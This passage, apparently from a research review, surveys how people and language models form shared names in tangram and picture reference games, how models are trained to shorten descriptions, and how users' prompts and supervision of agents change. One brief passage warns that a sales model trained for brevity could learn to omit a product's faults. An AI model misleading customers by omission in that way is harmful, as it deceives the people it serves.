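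Jones and colleagues suggest that people and models also see the figures differently. Two copies of GPT-5 can build on each other's descriptions because they interpret shapes in the same way, while a person and GPT-5 share less of an interpretation to build on. The preference for geometry over analogies supports this, and so do a few games between different models. When Zeng and colleagues paired GPT-5.2 with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, accuracy fell to 50% by the fourth round. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, it never rose above 63%. The difficulty may therefore be having an unfamiliar kind of partner, whether human or not. But these games had the same faults as the rest of the first basket study, and each pairing played at most twice.

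Other results fit this explanation less well. If a shared way of seeing were the main advantage of AI pairs, they should have done better than human-AI pairs from the start, but in the tangram game AI pairs began at 56% and human-AI pairs at 54%. With baskets, people understood GPT-5.2's first descriptions about as well as each other's. Both results suggest that the larger problem arises after the first round. However, baskets may leave less room for disagreement than tangrams, because people can describe them by their handles, colours and materials.

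Bingham (2026), in *TRACE*, tested six simpler models that score how well a text fits an image but cannot hold a conversation. Given a human director's first message about a tangram, they ranked the right figure first 15% to 39% of the time, compared with about 77% for people. In a larger set of 1,013 tangrams, figures that people named in many different ways were also harder for the two models tested on this set. The correlations were weak (−0.14 and −0.26) but suggest that people and models share some difficulty.

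A third possibility is that models make poor use of a game's earlier trials, but as matchers they can use them well. In Tan, Prystawski and colleagues (2025), *Context informs pragmatic interpretation in vision–language models*, four freely downloadable models read recorded tangram games between people and tried to identify each figure. Without earlier trials, they did only slightly better than chance. With earlier trials from the same game, they reached about 80% accuracy. Trials from other games brought them only to between 30% and 50%, so they had learned something specific to the players in each game.

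The models had mostly learned which words went with which figure. When Tan and colleagues removed all earlier trials about the figure being tested but kept the rest of the game, the models' accuracy was low again. The models also had an advantage over the human readers because they always saw the right answer, while people learned only whether their own choice was correct. The models' errors resembled people's only weakly. The correlation between a model's accuracy and people's on the same trials was between 0.10 and 0.27 when the trials were in their original order, compared with 0.42 between two groups of people.

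This kind of memory could explain why AI pairs do so well with long descriptions. A model can look up the exact wording of a 56-word description from an earlier round, so if the director repeats most of it, the matcher only needs to find the figure that went with those words last time. People are unlikely to remember a long list of triangles and diamonds, so they need a memorable name, such as "leaping dancer", and a partner who keeps using it.

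Models seem worse at that second part. In Jones and colleagues' first experiment, players stayed closer to the previous description of a figure if it had worked than if it had failed. The exception was GPT-5 directing a person. Partners took turns describing, so the successful description could have been the person's own, and GPT-5 may have been failing to adopt names its partner had already used successfully. With the humanlike prompt, descriptions did become more consistent after a success, but the human-AI pairs still lagged, so weak reuse can be only part of the problem.

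People may also have done most of the adapting in a different task. For *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) had people solve puzzles with GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model. One partner guided the other in building a pattern from pieces that were hard to tell apart. According to Zeng and colleagues' summary, people were more likely to adopt the model's terms than the model was to adopt theirs, and the partners' wording overlapped less as the rounds went on.

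Partners can correct a misunderstanding only if one of them notices it. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) looks more closely at puzzles in which the helper could not see what the worker was doing. As the worker, GPT-4.1 rarely asked questions or admitted doubt, and it sometimes just repeated the helper's vague description of a piece. Human helpers made few corrections. Similarly, in the basket game, GPT-5.2 typically repeated the director's whole description after placing a basket. A repeated description sounds like agreement, but the director can't tell from it which basket the model has chosen. A human matcher's "got it" is no more informative on its own, but people also asked questions when they were unsure, so their partners had better reason to trust it.

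## Training models to adapt their wording to a partner

Prompting a model to be brief is easier than prompting it to be brief at the right time. The blunt prompt made GPT-5.5 directors terse from the first round, before their partners had any history to draw on. People, by contrast, shorten their descriptions as they see what works, and several research teams have tried to train models to do the same.

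### Adapting during the game

In *Continual Adaptation for Efficient Machine Communication*, Hawkins, Kwon and colleagues (2019) changed a model's weights while it played. They give the example of a bedridden patient who first asks a nurse for "the medicine for my back pain in a small blue medicine bottle" and after a week just asks for the "back meds". Their method is a neural version of CHAI, which Robert Hawkins also led. The network's original weights represent how people in general use words, and the adjusted weights represent how the current partner uses them.

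The network had learned to caption photographs. After each trial, it took six small training steps to increase

log P(u | o) + log P(o | u) − R

where u is the partner's message and o is the target photograph. The first term makes the message a more likely caption for the target. The second makes the target a more likely choice than the other three photographs on the screen. R is a penalty that grows as the network's captions for unrelated photographs drift away from the original ones.

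Fifty-seven people each described four similar photographs to the network six times, and its accuracy as matcher rose from 37% to 93%. A copy with fixed weights, tested on the same messages, stayed slightly above the 25% expected from guessing. Most of the gain must therefore have come from what the network learned, since the messages had not become easier for the fixed copy.

The network also directed games with 53 people, and its messages became much shorter while accuracy stayed high. "A living room filled with lots of furniture" became "living room" by the third round. When a long caption succeeded, only the whole caption became more likely, so the researchers used a parser to pick out its noun phrases and trained the network on those too. In simulations, a plain penalty on length also shortened the captions, but only by cutting off their ends, so that "A group of people standing on a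 sandy beach" became "a group".

Larger models can adapt without new weights because they can reread the conversation. *Talk Less, Interact Better* (Hua and Artzi, 2024) tested whether five of them did, including GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Claude 3 Opus, which newer models have since overtaken. As matchers, the models read messages from recorded games between people. GPT-4 and Claude eventually reached 100% accuracy when the pictures appeared once and kept the same labels, possibly by linking words to labels without looking at the pictures. When the pictures were reordered on every trial, GPT-4 improved only from 88.9% to 91.2%.

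The same models did not become more efficient as directors. GPT-4, Gemini and Claude wrote longer messages as the game went on, and the two weaker models mostly repeated their first messages. When Hua and Artzi told the models to shorten their messages, the three stronger models did, but they kept introducing new words.

Hua and Artzi measured this with word novelty, which counts the words a director adds or replaces and ignores those the director drops. If "tall bird, long beak, folded wings, facing left" becomes "long beak", the novelty is zero. Unlike the Jaccard index, the measure does not penalise shortening. To get short messages with low novelty, they had to tell the models to reuse words from their earlier messages and to stop changing a message once it could get no shorter. They doubted that such a specific prompt would be useful outside reference games.

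### Learning from television scripts

Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025), in *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, looked for examples of shortening in ordinary conversation. They used software to find phrases that refer to the same thing in a set of 2,000 television scripts, and kept cases where a later phrase was shorter than the first. In an episode of *Frasier*, for instance, the host mentions "the Seattle Christmas parade" and later calls it "the parade" as he signs off.

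The researchers turned each case into a better and a worse continuation. In the better one, Frasier says "see you at the parade", while in the worse one he repeats the full name. The researchers made 11,106 pairs like this and 10,135 of the opposite kind, in which the full name is better because the character is mentioning the thing for the first time. Without the second kind, a model might learn to use "the parade" before anyone knows which parade is meant.

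The model also learned to write a special marker just before mentioning something again, so it has to classify the thing as new or already mentioned before it produces the words. Hua and colleagues taught the model to use the marker in a separate first stage, which penalised any change in its predictions for other words.

The second stage used all the pairs and minimised

L = −σ(r(y₁)) + σ(r(y₂)), where r(y) = β · log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

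Here x is the conversation so far, y₁ is the better continuation and y₂ the worse one. π is the model in training, π₀ is a fixed reference copy of it, and β sets the scale. The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. To lower L, the model has to make y₁ more likely than the reference copy does and y₂ less likely. A more common method, direct preference optimisation, uses only the gap between the two continuations, which can widen even while both become less likely. Hua and colleagues wanted to avoid this because their continuations often differed by only a few words.

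They trained two small, freely downloadable models, Google's Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters) and Meta's Llama 3.1 (8 billion), and tested them on two tasks unlike television dialogue. The first was a reference game with words instead of pictures. The director had to describe one of four similar items, such as a dustpan, a broom, a bucket and a laundry basket, to the matcher, GPT-4o-mini, without using any words on the cards. Each item came up six times.

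| Director | Characters per message, first round | Characters per message, last round | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Gemma | 42.1 | 31.0 | −26% |
| Trained Llama | 48.4 | 41.6 | −14% |

In one game, Gemma shortened its description of the dustpan from "the flat, rectangular thing with the handle that you sweep into" to "the rectangular thing". The trained models were slightly less accurate than the originals in the first round but nearly caught up by the end. Without the training, these models did not become more efficient, and neither did GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

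People playing the same game got down to an average of 17.3 characters, but this benchmark covers only directors who settled on stable wording. It excludes the 35.5% of the 200 human directors who kept changing their wording, some because they thought the instructions required it.

Hua and colleagues sorted the changes in 30 games and found that Gemma dropped a phrase and kept the rest in 62% of cases, close to the human figure of 66%. But some games went badly. In one, Gemma described a washer dryer as "the thing that is on the right", although the items were only words and the matcher saw them in a different order. The model had learned to write shorter messages but had not always learned which details would help.

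The second task used conversations in which a human assistant answers questions about public services from a document. The model had to complete one of the assistant's answers, and GPT-4o judged whether it used shorter phrases than another model or the human had. In 481 tests, the trained Gemma beat the untrained one 121 times and lost 45 times, with most of the rest tied. The trained Llama beat its untrained version 135 times and lost 46 times. Against the human assistants, Gemma won slightly more often than it lost (109 to 97) and Llama slightly less often (90 to 114).

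These tests could not detect whether a model shortened too much. Hua and colleagues chose only cases where the human assistant used a phrase at least two words shorter than the first mention, so shortening was always appropriate. The judge also rewarded the shorter phrase whether or not a user would understand it. The reference game is a better test because a matcher who cannot identify the item will pick the wrong one.

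Most of the training procedure was necessary. When Hua and colleagues trained the models only to imitate the better continuations, the models repeatedly copied their own first descriptions. When the researchers trained them on the pairs without the marker or the first stage, the models improved on the document task, but in the reference game Gemma's messages got longer and Llama's wording became less stable. The full procedure hardly affected general ability, with changes of +0.2 and −0.8 points on a broad benchmark.

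The scripts give the model examples of shortened phrases but do not teach it when a listener will understand them. A scriptwriter decides that the other characters will understand "the parade", so the training data contain no cases where a short phrase fails and the speaker has to return to a longer one. Hua and colleagues acknowledge that their models learn patterns in the data and do not weigh effort against the chance of being understood.

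### Rewarding the shortest message that works

In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) built that trade-off into the training. They had two copies of Gemma 3 (12 billion parameters) play reference games with each other, one as director and one as matcher. Each game had four pictures and 20 trials, so each picture was the target five times.

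On every trial, the director wrote four candidate messages and the matcher guessed a picture for each. The researchers then found the shortest message that led to the right guess:

t* = the candidate with the smallest |u| for which l = c

where |u| is the number of words in message u, l is the matcher's guess and c is the target. They preferred t* to every candidate that was longer or led to a wrong guess. If all four guesses were wrong, the trial produced no preferences. One of the four candidates, picked at random, then became part of the game's history, and the next trial began. After 500 games with photographs or 400 with tangrams, the researchers trained the director to make the preferred messages more likely than the others. The matcher did not change.

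Suppose that the target is a tangram that looks like a kneeling person with a pointed hat, and that another figure on the screen also seems to kneel. To keep the example short, the director writes only two candidates:

- A: "kneeling person with a pointed hat" (six words)
- B: "kneeling person" (two words)

In the first round, the matcher picks the right figure for A and the wrong one for B. Only A works, so the rule ranks A above B. Suppose A then enters the history. When the figure comes up again, the director writes the same two candidates. The matcher has now seen "kneeling person" in a message about this figure, so it picks the right figure for both. The rule now ranks B above A because both messages work and B is shorter.

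The table compares this rule with two alternatives that the researchers also tried.

| Rule | First round: A works, B fails | Second round: both work |
|---|---|---|
| Success alone | prefer A | no preference |
| Utterance cost alone | prefer B | prefer B |
| Success and cost | prefer A | prefer B |

Among messages that work in the current round, the combined rule rewards shorter ones more. The reward does not depend on the previous round's message, so the rule does not directly reward the director for shortening its messages from round to round. Messages get shorter over a game because the history allows shorter ones to succeed, and the director can see that history when it writes.

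Training the director only for success does not discourage extra detail, and its messages grew by 7% over a game. If the director is trained only to keep messages short, it never learns to be clear. Vaduguru and colleagues tested this second version only with AI matchers, and accuracy fell almost to the level of guessing with photographs and also dropped with tangrams.

### Games with human matchers

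People then played with the directors that had been trained with the combined rule. They saw new pictures and could only click on one. They played 63 games with photographs and 60 with tangrams.

| Change over a game | Photographs | Tangrams |
|---|---|---|
| Message length | 41% shorter | 29% shorter |
| Success | 16% higher | 27% higher |
| People's responses | 52% faster | 35% faster |

(The paper's abstract gives the first success figure as 15%.)

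People become familiar with the pictures during a game, which could make them faster and more accurate regardless of what the director writes. To control for this, Vaduguru and colleagues had each person play a second game with a different director, trained either on success alone or without any reward for efficiency. By the last round, people responded significantly faster to the director trained with the combined rule than to any of the others. That director's messages had fewer words, so part of the difference must be reading time. With photographs, people expressed no clear preference between the directors.

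The director trained with the combined rule, which also favors short messages, was less accurate than the one trained on success alone. The selection rule may be partly responsible. It counts a message as a success if the target is the matcher's best guess, however unsure the matcher is. A message that gives the target a 40% chance and the other three pictures 20% each therefore counts as much as one that gives the target a 100% chance, and the rule selects it if it is a word shorter. The RSA speaker would score these two messages very differently because it takes the listener's uncertainty into account. A rule based on that score should produce fewer risky names, though perhaps longer ones.

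The trained director also reused its own words, with low and falling word novelty. In one game, it stopped mentioning kites because two of the photographs had kites. Human tangram directors were similarly selective. But when Vaduguru and colleagues recorded games between people, 9 of 30 directors with photographs and 6 of 12 with tangrams kept changing their descriptions, and matchers took longer to respond to these directors.

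Names developed between two models also worked for people, which is encouraging because GPT-5 pairs in the game run by Jones and colleagues understood each other far better than they understood people. The training materials may explain some of the difference. Untrained Gemma could not write distinct descriptions of the tangrams, so Vaduguru and colleagues first trained both models on descriptions of the figures that people had written in one-off games. The models may therefore have learned to interpret the figures more as people do before they began to shorten their descriptions.

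The size of the effect also depends on the model. When the researchers applied the combined rule to Mistral's Pixtral model, its messages to an AI matcher shrank by only 13%, from about 9 words to 8.

### Whose words, and whose history?

In both projects, the trained model did all the describing. The first project used an AI matcher, and the human matchers in the second could click but not write. Jones and colleagues point out that Vaduguru and colleagues tested communication in one direction only. Nobody has shown that these models would adopt a name that a person proposes, which GPT-5 seemed to fail to do. The older network that learned during play learned people's words, but it played matcher and director in separate games.

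It is also unclear how much the short messages depended on a shared history. A stranger might understand "kneeling person" as well as the matcher who had seen the longer version, which would mean the director had learned to leave out needless detail. Low word novelty doesn't settle this, because a director could reuse its words with any partner. Neither project used artificial pairs, the check that Wang and colleagues applied to GPT-5. A simple alternative would be to show the last-round messages to people who had not played. If they did much worse than the original matchers, that would mean the messages depended on the game's history.

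### When brevity is the wrong target

In these games, the target is fixed before the director writes anything, so the shortest message that works is a reasonable thing to aim for. An instructor in CerealBar also decides how much to ask for, and there longer instructions can achieve more. Consider two instructions that a follower would carry out correctly:

| Instruction | Words | Cards | Words per card | Instructions per card |
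|---|---|---|---|---|
| "get the red square" | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| "get the red square, then the green stars" | 8 | 2 | 4 | 0.5 |

The rule that Vaduguru and colleagues used would favour the first instruction, and over many games the model would learn to give instructions for one card at a time. A rule based on words per card would treat the two equally. Only a rule that counts instructions, turns or time would favour the second. This problem does not arise when a separate program decides which cards to collect, as in the game by Kojima and colleagues, because the model then determines only how a fixed plan is worded.

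A model can also learn to be brief from a reward that doesn't count words. Wright and Suhr (2026), in *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze*, trained a model to describe objects in photographs for a simulated listener that predicts where a person would look after each word. One of their rewards gave credit only for the words up to the point where the listener's gaze first reached the object and for ending the message, so the model got no credit for any detail it added after that.

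In tests with people, training with predicted gaze cut descriptions from 15.4 words to as few as 4.0 and raised success from 75.2% to as much as 80.0%. Training with listeners that did not predict gaze raised success to as much as 86%, but with descriptions of up to 24.4 words. Each description was for a new object, so the models learned to be brief from the start rather than to adapt to a partner. The best length also depends on how serious a mistake would be. Six more successes per hundred may not justify twenty extra words when a mistake wastes one click, but they would if the listener were fetching medicine.

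Vaduguru and colleagues also warn about how success is defined, because a model that recommends products might persuade someone in very few words by leaving out something important. In a reference game, both players want the matcher to find the target, so a short message that succeeds serves them both. But a sales assistant trained to make a sale in as few words as possible could learn to omit a product's faults.

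### New partners and long gaps

Neither of the newer projects tested what happens when the partner changes. Their models' weights stay fixed after training, so a new conversation starts with no record of earlier ones. This corresponds to no pooling in CHAI. Such a model can return to long descriptions for a stranger, but after a name has worked with five people, the model cannot learn that it will probably work with a sixth.

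Adapting is harder when a new person joins a conversation whose history the model can still see. In every training game, the matcher had seen the same history as the director, so the director had no chance to learn that a name used earlier may be new to its partner. The directors in Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark's study returned to long descriptions when a new partner joined, but a model trained on these games might keep using "kneeling person".

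The 2019 project came closer to a test with new partners. Hawkins and colleagues let the network adapt to one person, then gave it other people's first descriptions of other photographs. Its accuracy was 2% lower than before it had adapted, compared with 10% lower when they left out the penalty R. With the penalty, then, learning one partner's words reduced the network's understanding of other people's only slightly. But the penalty also makes it harder to carry anything useful over to the next person. Hawkins and colleagues suggest, but did not test, adding a slower learning process that updates the network's starting point after many partners, which would be a form of partial pooling.

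No one tested long gaps between uses of a name either. Two games with Vaduguru and colleagues' directors took about 15 minutes, so people heard a name again within minutes of its last use. The simulated matcher had the whole game in its input, so the director never had to adjust for a partner who had forgotten a name. A patient can ask for the "back meds" after a week because the nurse has heard the phrase many times, but may need to describe the bottle again if the nurse has been away for a month.

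## How people's instructions to AI systems change outside games

Unlike players in a reference game, people who use AI systems for their own work choose their tasks and seldom repeat one exactly, and their conversation logs don't record what they hoped to get. Companies also keep replacing the models. *The User-In-Context Framework* (Fabes, Martin and Costanzo, 2026) adds that a chatbot with memory adapts to its user, so the user may face a different partner after 500 conversations than after ten. Some patterns from the games seem to appear in ordinary use, but it is often unclear whether people have changed how they write or different people have started using the systems.

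### Shorter requests, but from whom?

In *How To Do Things With Prompts*, Šekrst and Karlić (2026) compared 1,000 English prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025, all from ChatGPT conversations that users had shared publicly. Among prompts that asked for a task rather than for information, the share that named the action fell from 62.9% to 48.0%. For example, a user might now write "to English" instead of "translate this to English". Sentence fragments and pasted text with no instruction rose from about 8% to 17% of all requests.

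Prompts named the action less often in 2025 than in 2023, and very little of this drop occurred because the 2025 sample contained more later messages in a conversation, which can rely on earlier ones, as "Try again" does. If the rates for first and later messages had stayed at their 2023 levels, 62.3% of prompts in the 2025 sample would still have named the action. Among first messages alone, the share fell from 67.6% to 55.4%.

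Šekrst and Karlić think users have learned how much they can leave the model to infer. They acknowledge that the change could also come from new users, because ChatGPT's audience grew enormously between the two samples. In a small sample of prompts from a Reddit community that discusses prompting techniques, they found the opposite change.

*Exploring Human-LLM Conversations* (2024) found that users' prompts also became shorter and simpler after the first one in a conversation, and suggested that people take more care over their opening message. A follow-up such as "make it more formal" can be brief because the text it refers to is already on the screen. Tangram descriptions also get shorter, but in that case people are describing the same thing again.

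### Following the same people

In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) followed about 12,000 people who began using Microsoft's Bing Copilot chatbot between April and September 2024. To separate changes in how individuals write from changes in who is writing, they also sampled about 1,000 conversations a day to represent new users as a whole. Users' sentences in that sample grew about 50% longer over the six months, while individual users' sentences grew only 6% to 10% longer.

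Most of the rise came from people who joined later and wrote differently from the start. In CerealBar, the average may instead have changed because weaker players left. Frequent Copilot users also wrote longer sentences than occasional users, but they already did so in their first conversations, so practice can't explain most of the difference.

Sentence length is only a rough measure of how people give instructions, since a long request can consist of many short sentences. The averages could also hide people who changed in opposite directions, as Hicke and Tomlinson point out.

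People may settle into habits quickly. In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) separated what people asked for from how they asked. In "Please write a Python program", for example, "please" is part of the wording and the rest is the request. They analysed about 140,000 conversations from 2023 and 2024 by 7,955 users, identified by IP address. The conversations came from WildChat, a public collection of chats with OpenAI's models by people who agreed to share their logs in return for free access.

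For regular users, they counted a new type of request or wording whenever it differed enough from everything the person had written before. After i conversations, the average numbers of types were close to

requests = 0.645 · i + 0.898

wordings = 1.004 · ln(i + 0.768) + 0.450

People kept bringing new tasks but rarely found new ways to ask. By these formulas, the number of request types rises from about four after five conversations to about fourteen after twenty, while the number of wording types rises only from about two to three or four.

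Different users settled on different wordings, much as different pairs settled on different names for the same tangram. But the chatbot kept no memory between conversations, so it could not have learned any one user's phrasing. These wordings are better described as personal habits than as conventions.

Zhu and colleagues argue that a user's first few conversations shape these habits. People who wrote "please" in any of their first five conversations used it in 29% of later ones, compared with 2.5% for everyone else. Since some people are simply more polite, the researchers tried to allow for individual differences with the model

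logit(p) = β₀ + β₁ · Prime + β₂ · k + b

Here p is the probability that a person uses the word in conversation k, and logit(p) is the logarithm of p / (1 − p). Prime is 1 if the word appeared in the person's first five conversations and 0 otherwise, and b is the person's general tendency to use the word. The estimate of β₁ was large for every word tested.

However, Prime and b are both fixed for each person, so the model can separate their effects only by assuming that they are unrelated. That assumption is unlikely to hold, because a polite person is more likely to write "please" both early on and later. A better test would be to show new users randomly chosen examples of phrasing and check whether they still used that phrasing months later.

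People may also adjust to a partner's style immediately. In *Out of sync*, Nixon, Choi and colleagues (2026) added an AI teammate called Alex Ivy to the weekly group chats of 17 undergraduate teams for five weeks. Each chat lasted about ten minutes. Of the 50 students who took part, 48 let the researchers use their data. Nine randomly chosen teams had a "Cognitive Agent" that questioned quick agreement, and the other eight had a "Supportive Agent" that invited quieter members to contribute.

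Students used more social language when replying to the Supportive Agent than to the Cognitive Agent. The difference appeared in the first session and did not grow. It was estimated at 0.81 standard deviations, but the evidence is marginal (p = 0.095) and the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.18 to 1.81, so there may have been no difference.

A study this small could also have missed a gradual increase. The main analysis covered only four sessions, leaving out the third, which had a technical fault, and a sixth, which had a much longer task prompt. The researchers had also reconfigured both agents after the first session. The agent had no memory of individual students, so shared names had little chance to develop. Students mostly replied to the agent rather than directing it, so the study is evidence about conversational style, not about how efficiently people give instructions.

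### Writing more for a better model

A new model may change how people word their instructions. Zhu and colleagues identified 246 people who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and their wording became more varied when they switched. But these people chose when to switch, and some may have switched because they had a new kind of task.

Jahani and colleagues avoided this problem in their image experiment by randomly assigning its 1,893 participants to models without telling them which one they had. Prompts for DALL-E 3 were 24% longer on average than those for the older DALL-E 2, and the gap widened over ten attempts. Nouns and adjectives made up almost the same share of the words with both models, so the extra words probably added detail rather than padding. The experiment took place in December 2023, and newer image generators have since overtaken both models.

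CerealBar instructors also wrote more for better followers, apparently to ask for more work. In the DALL-E experiment, everyone had a single picture to reproduce, so longer prompts described the same goal in more detail. The extra detail helped only if the model could use it. When the researchers ran the DALL-E 3 prompts through DALL-E 2, the results were no better than with prompts written for DALL-E 2.

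The estimate that about half of the improvement came from the prompts is imprecise. The total improvement was 0.0164 on the researchers' scale of image similarity, and the prompts contributed 0.0079 (p = 0.024). That p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.001 to 0.015, or from less than a tenth to about nine-tenths of the improvement.

Jahani and colleagues also offer a simple model of how much effort people put into a prompt. The quality of the result is

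Q = 1 − e^(−θsx)

where θ is the model's capacity, s is the user's skill and x is the user's effort. Each unit of effort costs k, so the user chooses the x that makes Q − kx as large as possible:

x = ln(θs / k) / (θs)

The researchers write that a more capable model leads the user to put in more effort, but their formula implies this only while θs is below about 2.72k. Above that point, a more capable model leads to less effort, as the table shows for k = 0.1.

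| Capacity × skill (θs) | Best effort (x) | Quality (Q) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 2.7 | 0.33 |
| 0.27 | 3.7 | 0.63 |
| 0.50 | 3.2 | 0.80 |
| 0.90 | 2.4 | 0.89 |

Extra detail is hardly worth writing for a weak model, but it is worth writing for a better one, and much of it becomes unnecessary for a very good one. The same formula could therefore explain both the longer image prompts and why some ChatGPT users leave out the verb, although nobody has tested it on both.

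### Refining an answer or accepting it

Users can also write a rough request and improve the result through follow-up messages, much as tangram partners worked out a description together. *A paradox of AI fluency* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) studied this in about 27,000 WildChat conversations, sampled at 1,000 a month from May 2023 to July 2025. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the user's fluency with AI in each conversation as high, moderate, low or minimal, based on a list of 17 skilled behaviours and 7 unskilled ones. The main analysis leaves out two large groups of unusual conversations, including those based on a viral prompt template.

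In 93% of high-fluency conversations, users worked with the model to refine the goal and questioned its answers. Users did this in fewer than 1% of minimal-fluency conversations, where they tended to accept the model's answers. But this contrast is partly a result of how fluency was rated, because repeated refinement counted as a skilled behaviour and passive acceptance as an unskilled one.

Signs of failure appeared in 64% of high-fluency conversations, compared with 24% of minimal-fluency ones, an apparent paradox. Fluent users attempted harder tasks, which Potts and Sudhof rated at 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.5 for the minimal group. They also objected when something went wrong, which left much more evidence in the transcript than accepting a wrong answer would. Language models had to judge failure from the conversation alone because there was no known target to check against,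 as there is in a reference game. The real gap could therefore be much smaller than 40 points.

Potts and Sudhof compare conversations and do not follow the same users over time, so they cannot show that anyone became more fluent with practice. Anthropic's *Learning curves* (2026) comes slightly closer by comparing people by when they signed up for its chatbot, Claude. Those who had joined at least six months earlier refined their work with Claude more often and were less likely to hand over a whole task. Claude also rated their conversations successful about 5 percentage points more often, a gap that shrank to about 3 points when the comparison was limited to the same kinds of task.

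This difference could come from practice, from skilled people signing up early, or from people giving up after poor results. Anthropic acknowledges the last two possibilities. The Copilot results suggest that early differences between users are the more likely explanation, though those results come from another product and weaker models.

### Handing more work to agents

Unlike a chatbot that only writes answers, an AI agent can carry out many steps after a single instruction, which makes it more like a CerealBar follower. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, from October 2025 to April 2026. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it.

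Claude also rated how expert each user seemed at the task. A typical prompt led to about five actions, such as reading a file or running a command, in novice sessions and twelve in expert sessions. Much of this gap seems to come from other differences between the sessions. After Anthropic adjusted for the type and value of the work, the user's occupation, the model and the month, each step up the five-point expertise scale was associated with 9% more actions. Over four steps, that compounds to 41% more actions (1.09⁴ = 1.41), compared with 140% more before the adjustment.

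An agent that keeps failing may also take many actions to achieve one goal. But expert sessions ended in verified success about twice as often as novice sessions, so the extra actions were probably not just failed attempts. The coding sessions suggest that how much people can get done with one instruction depends on their knowledge of the task as well as the follower's skill. They do not show how the same person's instructions change, because Anthropic compared sessions rather than following individual users over time.

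People seem to supervise agents differently as they gain experience. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, another Anthropic study found that new users let Claude Code work without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and that experienced users did so more often. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* adds that experienced users interrupted it more. They may have moved from checking every step to watching for problems, but the differences could also partly reflect who keeps using the tool, since people who dislike it are unlikely to use it for hundreds of sessions.

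Product changes make later trends even harder to interpret. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users were approving 97% of permission requests and announces that, on several plans, the agent will now work for longer without asking. Users on those plans can therefore give the agent more freedom without having decided to trust it more.
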